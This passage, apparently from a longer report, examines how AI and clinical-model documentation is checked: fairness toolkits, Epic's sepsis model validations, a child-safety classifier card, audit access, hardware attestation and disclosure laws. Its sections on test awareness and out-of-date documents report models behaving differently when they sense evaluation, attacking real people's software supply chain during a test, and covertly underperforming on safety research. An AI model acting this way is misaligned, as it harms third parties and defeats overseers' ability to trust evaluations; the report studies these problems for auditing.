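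Another solution is to attach new questions to a process that people already have to follow. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Where fairness work lacked resources, practitioners often "piggybacked" on existing requirements, such as privacy assessments. This gave them access to teams that might otherwise have ignored them, but they worried that the tactic would compromise the work in the long run. Privacy assessments mainly cover how a company handles personal data, so a question about whether the model should exist at all would fit awkwardly.

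Making a form easier to fill in can also defeat its purpose. Several participants in Heger and colleagues' study wanted drop-down menus and automatic answers, but the researchers support automation only for simple facts. Most of these interviews took place before ChatGPT, and language models can now do much of the searching and copying that people complained about.

### Is it just box-ticking?

Critics say that checklists and similar tools create a checkbox culture, in which a team completes a procedure and considers the ethical question settled. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) examined this charge with 30 machine learning practitioners in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* A fairness toolkit is a software library that calculates measures of fairness and can adjust a model to improve them. Although a toolkit isn't a document, it raises the same worry, because a team can run every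 test without asking what the tests mean.

The practitioners talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had used one of two popular toolkits. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness measures. They did the first task without a toolkit, received a tutorial on one, and then used it for a second medical task. Balayn and colleagues counted how many people used the toolkit uncritically, for example by applying every measure without considering whether it suited the case.

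| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None before the study | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| A lot | 2 of 11 |

This supports the charge, especially for beginners, who are most likely to need a toolkit. But the groups are small. If experience made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large between the first and last groups, in the same direction, about 6 percent of the time.

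The same study also found evidence in the toolkits' favour. Before the tutorial, the beginners rarely thought about fairness. Afterwards they discussed who might suffer from the model's errors and how to balance fairness against accuracy, though some did so superficially. The toolkits may therefore have led to a shallow check where there would have been none, which is an improvement unless it makes the team overconfident. They did not seem to affect how people thought about wider questions of harm, such as whether a hospital should use a model for the task at all.

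The toolkit may not account for all of the change. The beginners had answered many questions about harm before the second task, and one said that the discussion had influenced them more than the software. Other results also suggest that conversation matters. All ten participants who had learned about fairness partly through contact with researchers or with colleagues from other fields chose measures to suit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at every measure without considering what it meant.

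Lack of time also causes box-ticking. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try two toolkits for the first time and surveyed others online. They attributed misuse of the toolkits largely to the limited time that organisations allow for fairness work, which suggests that a better tool would solve only part of the problem.

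Filling in documents sometimes makes people think seriously, even without outside pressure. Some people who completed Heger and colleagues' long form found it thought-provoking, and one valued the questions even when people couldn't answer them. One team at the company had already started keeping its own short record of where its data came from, after a useful dataset became unusable because its documentation was missing. Winecoff and Bogen cite research in which documentation helped teams discuss how, and whether, to label people's gender in a dataset.

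Documents can also give staff grounds to object. The practitioners who helped Madaio and colleagues design their fairness checklist wanted it partly for this reason, and some of Chang and Custis's interviewees worked at companies that required documentation before a product could pass its launch review. An engineer who points out that a required section is empty is enforcing a company rule, which is much safer than accusing a colleague of carelessness. The interviews make this believable, but we can't tell from them how often such objections succeed. Several participants in Balayn and colleagues' study said they could draw attention to a harm, but whoever had requested the model would decide whether to use it.

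Whether the writer expects questions may explain much of the difference between the good and bad cases. The people who gave one-line answers to Heger and colleagues had no reader waiting for the form. A product manager at a company that runs its meetings around documents told Chang and Custis that people wrote more carefully because they expected follow-up questions. A consultant described a team in which analysts wrote the requirements, developers built from them and testers checked the result, so a poor document quickly caused trouble for a colleague. This explanation combines remarks from separate small studies, and none of the researchers tested it by varying who would read the documents. A hospital committee could still act on it with little effort by telling the vendor, before sending its questionnaire, that it will go through the answers in a meeting with the engineers who wrote them.

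## Comparing documents with the systems they describe

An engineer can answer every question carefully and still be wrong about how a model will perform in another hospital. Finding such errors requires testing the model and comparing the results with the document. Researchers have done this repeatedly with models from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software whose products include a sepsis alert.

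### Epic's model briefs

Epic gives its customers a "model brief" for each of its predictive models, which serves much the same purpose as a model card. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the briefs for 12 widely used models with 15 published guidelines on what developers should report. Together the guidelines, which included the original model card proposal, contained 220 different items. Four reviewers independently decided which items applied to each brief and which it covered, and a fifth person settled disagreements.

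The median brief covered 39 percent of the items that applied to it, and the best covered 47 percent. All 12 briefs described the training data, the intended use and the predicted outcome. They also gave an AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it (guessing scores 0.5). None gave a confidence interval for any result. Only four described a test on outside data, and only four broke down performance by subgroup.

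The reviewers gave the vendor the benefit of the doubt, even counting an instruction to contact a support representative as a description of how to test a model in a new setting. On the other hand, no developer could reasonably be expected to report all 220 items, and Lu and colleagues warn against treating the items as equally important, so the particular gaps matter more than the 39 percent. Some gaps were easy to close. After Epic's data scientists discussed an early version of the paper with the researchers, the company added confidence intervals and details on missing data to its briefs.

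### The sepsis model at Michigan

A complete brief can still give a misleading figure. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of Epic's sepsis model with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. It found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported one between 0.76 and 0.83.

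They also counted the alerts the model would produce at a score of 6 or higher. The remaining counts in the table come from subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model failed to flag 67 percent of hospital stays with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), and 88 percent of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis (6,128 of 6,971). To estimate what the model added to ordinary care, the researchers counted the flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. There were 183, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

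In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's figure differed from his team's. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It therefore measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

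The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score. The higher score would look like a successful prediction under Epic's definition, but the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

A hospital committee might have suspected some of this from the brief, since the brief defined the outcome. A clinician who knew how unreliable billing codes are could have asked Epic to repeat the test with another definition. But nobody could have calculated the 0.63 without the model's scores and a record of what happened to the patients.

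### What later tests found

The Michigan result came from one hospital system, so it could have been unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 outside studies of Epic's models and compared the pooled results with Epic's own figures.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies | Outside studies |
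|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care, was almost exactly right. For sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, Patel and colleagues found that Epic's confidence intervals lay above those from outside evaluations.

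Differences between patients could account for much of the gap for the end-of-life index and the readmission models. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index covered only cancer patients, for whom it did worst. In the third, which covered people aged 65 and over, the AUC was 0.82, still below Epic's figure but much closer. The readmission studies included a Swiss hospital and a group of patients receiving antibiotics at home.

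The results also varied greatly between hospitals. In one study of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.72. Epic's interval for the readmission model, 0.73 to 0.74, was narrow but came from a single site. It accounts for chance among that site's patients but not for differences between hospitals, so a committee that used it to predict the model's performance at its own hospital would be far too confident.

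Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic staff had given the researchers the company's own range, 0.83 to 0.86, in a video meeting. This time the vendor's figures were close to the outside results, if anything slightly low. The new version also did better than the old one at every site.

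Even with an accurate AUC, each hospital still has to find out which alert threshold to use and what share of flagged patients have sepsis. To catch 60 percent of cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while MetroHealth in Cleveland could use 35. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied MetroHealth's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

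The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the alert caught about 42 percent of all cases (0.60 × 0.70). The exclusion is defensible, because someone who arrives with sepsis needs a diagnosis more than a prediction, but a committee should know about it before deciding how many nurses to assign to screening.

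The result also depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Of the Michigan patients whose score ever passed the threshold, about one in eight developed sepsis. But only about one in 69 of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis. A vendor could truthfully publish either figure, and how nurses experienced the alert would depend on how often it repeated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that most validation studies lack a comprehensive approach to this problem.

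The definition of sepsis also still matters. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained version 2 to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues used the same definition in their test. Sepsis-3 is a much better definition than billing codes, but a hospital that judges its care by other criteria could see different results.

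All four health systems had also adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it, so each had a slightly different version. A central brief can describe how Epic builds such models, but only the hospital can document the version it uses. Patel and colleagues recommend first running a model with its scores hidden from staff and comparing the scores with what happens to the patients.

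### A card for a child-safety classifier

Hospitals can test a model against their own records, but outsiders have much less chance of testing software that looks for images of child sexual abuse, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. Online platforms can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints, but need a classifier to find new ones. Platforms have had to choose among a few classifiers with almost no published evidence of how well each one works.

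OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026), published on 16 November with a free classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), is an exception. It covers the model's design, data, intended uses and known limitations, and includes test results by estimated age, race and sex. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on data from past cases.

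Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that knowing a classifier's precision and recall helps a platform choose a detection threshold and decide when a person should review an image. Precision is the share of flagged images that show abuse, and recall is the share of abusive images that the classifier flags. A lower threshold raises recall but sends more harmless images to reviewers, so the right choice depends partly on how many reviewers the platform has.

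OpenAI also compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images uploaded by users. According to the company's figures, reproduced in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10 to about 19 percent, and reviewers would have 480 fewer images to check.

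The most troubling result is that the classifier correctly flagged only about 61.3 percent of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed about 38.7 percent of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. An overall figure would hide this gap. A platform that knows about it could lower its threshold for flagging images, which would catch more abusive images from every group but also cause more false alarms.

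Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the article, led the original model card proposal, so she is hardly neutral about whether companies should publish cards. But Rodriguez and colleagues do not excuse the classifier's faults, and they want OpenAI to investigate the disparity and demonstrate an improvement. They also note that US racial categories are a poor measure of appearance, and that results on the test images may differ from results in real use.

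Platforms can check only some of these figures. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the launch, explains that an organisation must apply for access and have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Its reviewers can then work out the classifier's precision. One early partner, the AI company fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. But reviewers who see only flagged images can't tell what the classifier missed, so most platforms will be unable to check the 61.3 percent figure, which measures recall.

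An independent body with legal access to such images could repeat the test. NCMEC has the data, but it also helped design the classifier. Platforms would benefit at least as much from model cards for competing classifiers. At present, a platform that objects to OpenAI's 61.3 percent might switch to a product whose figure is lower but unpublished.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a sepsis model, a large language model can behave differently when something in its instructions or surroundings suggests that it is being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

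The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may have acted in those cases as it would have anyway, so the figure does not show that it behaved better.

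Anthropic's system card for the model includes a measure closer to the effect on behaviour. The company used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a substantive choice. It found strong signs in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audit, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer using the name cheema objects that the card gives little or no idea of how, or how much, the model's choices changed.

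The objection is good, because the missing number could matter more than the one in the card. Suppose an audit finds harmful behaviour in 2 percent of transcripts, and awareness of the test influenced a choice in another 43 percent. If awareness never prevented any harm, 2 percent is a fair estimate. If it prevented harm in one in ten of those 43 percent, the model would have behaved harmfully in about 6 percent of transcripts without it (2 + 4.3). Both assumptions are invented, and readers have no good way to choose between them using the card. Anthropic could narrow the range by running the same tests with the internal signs of awareness suppressed, although this can also change the model's behaviour in other ways.

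During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

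Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing a bad test result on the grounds that the model thought nobody was real, since the model can be wrong. For an auditor reading a system card, a model's awareness of a test is therefore a reason to discount good behaviour, but it does little to excuse bad behaviour. The problem is probably growing, as *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

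### When a document is out of date

A result that was accurate when published can become misleading when the model, its users or the available evidence changes. In August 2025, almost three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. A committee at one of them could easily have read the encouraging results for version 2 and assumed they applied to the version it was using. Lu and colleagues found that only five of 11 briefs stated which version of the model they described.

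New findings can also make a model's documentation incomplete, even when the model stays the same. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 percent when it was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI published these results weeks after the model's release. A company planning to use the model for safety research would have needed this later report as well as the long system card, even though an auditor might well have thought the card sufficient.

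A model card would be safer to rely on if it gave a date by which the developer promised to review it and listed findings since the first version. A buyer could then tell whether the developer had reviewed an unchanged card or forgotten it.

### What each kind of access allows

The number of these problems an auditor can find depends on what the developer lets them see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguished between auditors who can only send inputs to a model and those who can also examine its internal workings. They treated access to the developer's data, code, records and internal test results as a separate kind. The table adapts their distinctions.

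| Access | What an auditor can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Gaps, contradictions and poor matches with the buyer's needs | Whether a plausible figure is true |
| Queries to the model | Error rates on the auditor's own cases | Rare failures and the reasons for errors |
| The model's weights | Internal signs that it recognises a test; failures found by searching from the inside | Tests that the developer ran but did not publish |
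| Weights, staff and internal records | Whether the document matches what the team did | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

The Michigan researchers needed only query access. They never saw the inside of Epic's model, but they used its scores and the patients' records to show that the brief was a poor guide to the model's performance at their hospital. When a model has one task and a hospital already records the outcomes, auditors can answer most questions about accuracy with query access.

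Testing a small random sample of requests is much less adequate for a general-purpose model whose worst failures are rare. Suppose an auditor sends *n* randomly chosen requests and sees no harmful response. If the true rate of harmful responses is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 300 harmless responses, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless responses. The auditor would still be assuming that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model doesn't recognise them as a test.

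An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers inside it, can search for failures more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would push the output furthest towards one. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally does not display, or look for internal signs of test awareness like those that Anthropic reported. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need this kind of access for rigorous work.

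Developers reasonably object to sharing a model's weights, because a copy is worth a great deal to a competitor or a criminal. Casper and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the risk, such as letting auditors run their tests through a restricted connection or on the developer's premises. These arrangements protect the weights but leave the developer in control of the equipment, so the auditor has to trust that the model on the machine is the one customers will use.

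An auditor can't tell from a model's weights whether the developer ran five tests and reported only the best result. Finding that out requires internal records and people willing to explain them. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits of the leading AI companies also depend on how much access the auditor has. A hospital is unlikely to get this much access to a vendor, but it could ask for the findings of an auditor who has it.

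### Tying a claim to a model

An auditor's report also has to be about the right model. A vendor could let an auditor test one version and sell another, or report a result from a test that never took place. Cryptography can make both deceptions much harder.

The method starts with a hash, a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, so the hash identifies the file. A vendor can publish the hash of a model's weights in the model card without revealing the weights. Anyone who later receives a copy of the weights can calculate its hash and check whether the two match.

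A fingerprint identifies the model but is no evidence that anyone tested it. For this, the test can take place in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that is meant to prevent even the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. If a group of hospitals wanted to test a vendor's sepsis alert in this way, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The vendor loads the model's weights, and the hospitals load their test records. Both are encrypted, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
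2. The hardware calculates a hash of the model, the records and the test program.
3. The program runs the model on the records and calculates the error rates.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes and the results, using a secret key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.
5. A buyer checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the model's hash with that of the alert it is about to install.

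In symbols, the signed statement is

*S* = Signₖ(*H*(model), *H*(data), *H*(program), result),

where *H* is the hash formula and *k* is the secret key. If the vendor changed the result or any of the hashes, the signature would no longer be valid.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses secure hardware to produce signed evidence about a model's training and test results. It is meant to stop a dishonest developer from putting false information in a model card or datasheet. The paper also proposes an "inference card", which links a particular output to the model and input that produced it. A borrower who was refused a loan could use one to prove which model had scored her application, although the card would not explain the score.

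In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues focused on safety benchmarks when the developer wants to keep the model secret and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret. They built a working prototype and ran it on Llama 3.1, which shows that the approach is feasible. But Meta had already published that model's weights, so a failure of the protection would have done little harm.

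An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that shows someone ran a calculation correctly but doesn't reveal the secret numbers used in it. A buyer who checks one doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the test, so this approach is very hard to apply to the largest models.

These methods are most valuable where neither side trusts the other. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the United States and China are in this position on AI safety. Chinese officials may distrust an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models, and American officials get little reassurance from a safety pledge that outsiders cannot verify. Dong points to Cold War arms control, in which neither side had to rely solely on the other's word because they had seismic monitoring, satellite images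 and inspections.

### What a signed result leaves open

Epic's original figures could have passed all of these checks. If the company had run its test in secure hardware, using billing codes to identify sepsis, the hardware would have signed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The signature would have been valid and the calculation correct, but the model would have performed no better at Michigan. The hardware can confirm which records the test used, but it can't show whether their labels were sensible or whether they resemble a hospital's own patients.

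A vendor could also sign many results and publish only one, and the published certificate would still be authentic. If a poor model had a 5 percent chance of passing each test by luck, and the vendor tried 20 different sets of records, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. To prevent this, the vendor would have to commit to the records in advance or enter every run in a public log.

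The fingerprint may also cover too little. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so a hash of the weights alone would be the same for both. A useful fingerprint would have to include the safeguards and the standing instructions. Epic's second sepsis model, by contrast, has different weights at every hospital that adjusts it. A certificate for the central version would not match any of these adjusted versions, and each hospital would need a new test.

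Hardware also cannot confirm statements about things other than calculations, such as a claim that the vendor consulted nurses. An auditor still has to rely on records and interviews to check these.

Someone also has to connect the result to the decision. AISI describes a safety case, a method long used in other industries, as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. Technical verification can strengthen the evidence but cannot supply the argument. A vendor might claim that its sepsis alert will save lives and offer a signed error rate as evidence, but the claim also requires that the alert comes early enough, nurses respond to it, and the patients it flags would otherwise have been treated too late. At Michigan, the model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly.

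## Laws that require documents, and how companies have complied

A hospital can refuse to buy a model that the vendor won't document, but job applicants and the general public have no such bargaining power. Several governments have therefore made documents compulsory. The table compares six sets of rules by who can read the documents and who checks them.

| Rules | Required documents | Who can read them | Who checks them |
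|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit of a hiring tool; notice to candidates | The public (a summary); candidates | An independent auditor produces the figures; a city agency acts mainly on complaints |
| Canada, directive on automated decisions | Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The public | Expert reviewers, from level II upwards |
| United States, HTI-1 (until 28 December 2026) | 31 source attributes for each predictive tool | Users of the health record software | Certification bodies check that the software can display them |
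| European Union, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Technical documentation; instructions for use | Regulators; customers | Often the provider itself, sometimes an outside body |
| European Union, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; information for businesses that build on the model; summary of training data | Regulators; those businesses; the public | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | The public, with redactions | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue |

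### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to audit certain automated tools that they use for hiring or promotion. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes this law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

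The auditor compares sexes and racial or ethnic groups by their impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, a group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, divided by the highest share for any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 could still have complied.

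Few employers have published audit reports or notices. In the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a wider search, and by November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

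Neither search can establish that nearly all employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave the score, which outsiders can't observe. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit that it chose not to post. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

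The compliance rate could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range. If half of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would put the rate at about 9 percent. If one in ten did, it would be about 46 percent.

Employers' discretion may also explain why the published results are so favorable. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may really produce results that even, but an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. An employer that stays silent also looks the same as one with no tool to audit, so economists would expect silence to be common, even though the law nominally forbids it.

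### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could change the results. Applicants don't have to state their sex or race, and an auditor can't assign them to a group if they don't. The invented figures below show how much the results can change.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
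| Applicants who did not | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 68 of 130 | 51 of 130 | 0.75 |

The employer would publish 0.84 and appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no violation of the rule. After accounting for the missing applicants, they found that many of the tools could be violating it. A reported ratio slightly above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a tool didn't discriminate, though these findings don't show that the tools did.

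The law's measure for tools that score candidates has a different weakness. It can miss a large disparity among the top scorers, where employers make their decisions, because the auditor calculates only the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

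Auditors may also lack the access to do better. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the model's workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2024) described trouble getting the data they needed and worried that such loose rules would let others choose favourable figures.

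Even a good audit can be hard to find, because the city has no central collection. Some employers posted each year's audit at the same web address, replacing the last one. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they could check it. Job seekers were supposed to be among the main readers, but Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* concludes that they can't be expected to find or use the audits. An applicant who did find one would learn nothing about her own score, and would have no right to a human review instead unless another law required it.

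### The state's review of enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

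The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and the way the company had posted the results. Both teams read the same kind of public document, so the difference probably came more from how carefully they read than from how much access they had. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

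All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so the review covered only employers that had at least tried to comply. Neither the one problem nor the 17 can be used to estimate how many other employers ignored the law.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had forced it to depend on complaints. The first point is weak, because a department that receives few complaints and rarely looks for violations would have little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to start its own investigations, but the comptroller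 found that it had this power and rarely used it.

### Canadian departments and American hospitals

Canada avoids one of New York's problems because federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments, the scored questionnaires described earlier, and the government puts them on one website. But the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions, and the department usually decides first whether its system is one of them. If it has published nothing, an outsider faces the same uncertainty as the students in New York. Peer review doesn't resolve this, since reviewers can correct only assessments that a department has written.

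The American rule on health software is clearer in scope, because it applies to predictive tools that vendors supply with certified products. Certification can establish that the software displays the 31 source attributes, but not that a sepsis alert is as accurate as stated. The hospital still has to test the alert's accuracy, as the outside studies of Epic's first model showed.

HTI-5 will end the requirement on 28 December, less than two years after it began. Lu and colleagues counted what Epic's model briefs contained before the rule existed, so their count is a good baseline for judging its effect. Researchers could repeat the count on documents from 2025 and 2026, and again a year after the requirement ends. If the documents included more of the information under the rule and less afterward, that would be much better evidence for a mandate than anything from New York. Vendors may keep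 publishing the information because hospitals ask for it, in which case removing the rule would do less harm than its supporters fear.

### Separate readers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires different information for regulators, customers and the public. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider of such a system must write technical documentation on its design, data, testing and human oversight, and show it to regulators when they ask. The provider must also give customers instructions for use, which cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to supervise it. The public gets much less, mainly an entry in an EU database for many of these systems.

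A company selling the same hiring tool in New York and Paris might have to give European officials a long, confidential file, while its New York customers would publicly post a page of impact ratios. The European file would probably be more useful to an auditor, but a rejected applicant couldn't see it.

Nobody can yet say how well companies comply, because the duties have not started. They were postponed in 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. In many cases, the provider will assess its own compliance before selling the system.

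The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Many of the largest developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the businesses that build products on the model. For example, the energy used in training is for regulators, while advice on how to integrate the model is for downstream providers. The public receives a separate summary of the training data, and the code only encourages companies to consider publishing the rest of the documentation.

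This division could help the vendor of a tool that summarises patients' notes, which earlier had only another company's system card to consult. It also makes counts of published documents harder to interpret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives points only for public information, so a company could complete every line of the European form and still earn a low score. A low score is evidence that the public knows little about a model, but it doesn't show that the company has broken European law.

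The rules on disclosing severe risks don't cover most models. Chae and colleagues point out that the European rules mainly apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's to those trained with more than 10²⁶. Most of the open-weight models whose cards they studied fall below both thresholds, so a hospital that adapts one of these models will usually have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

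### California's SB 53

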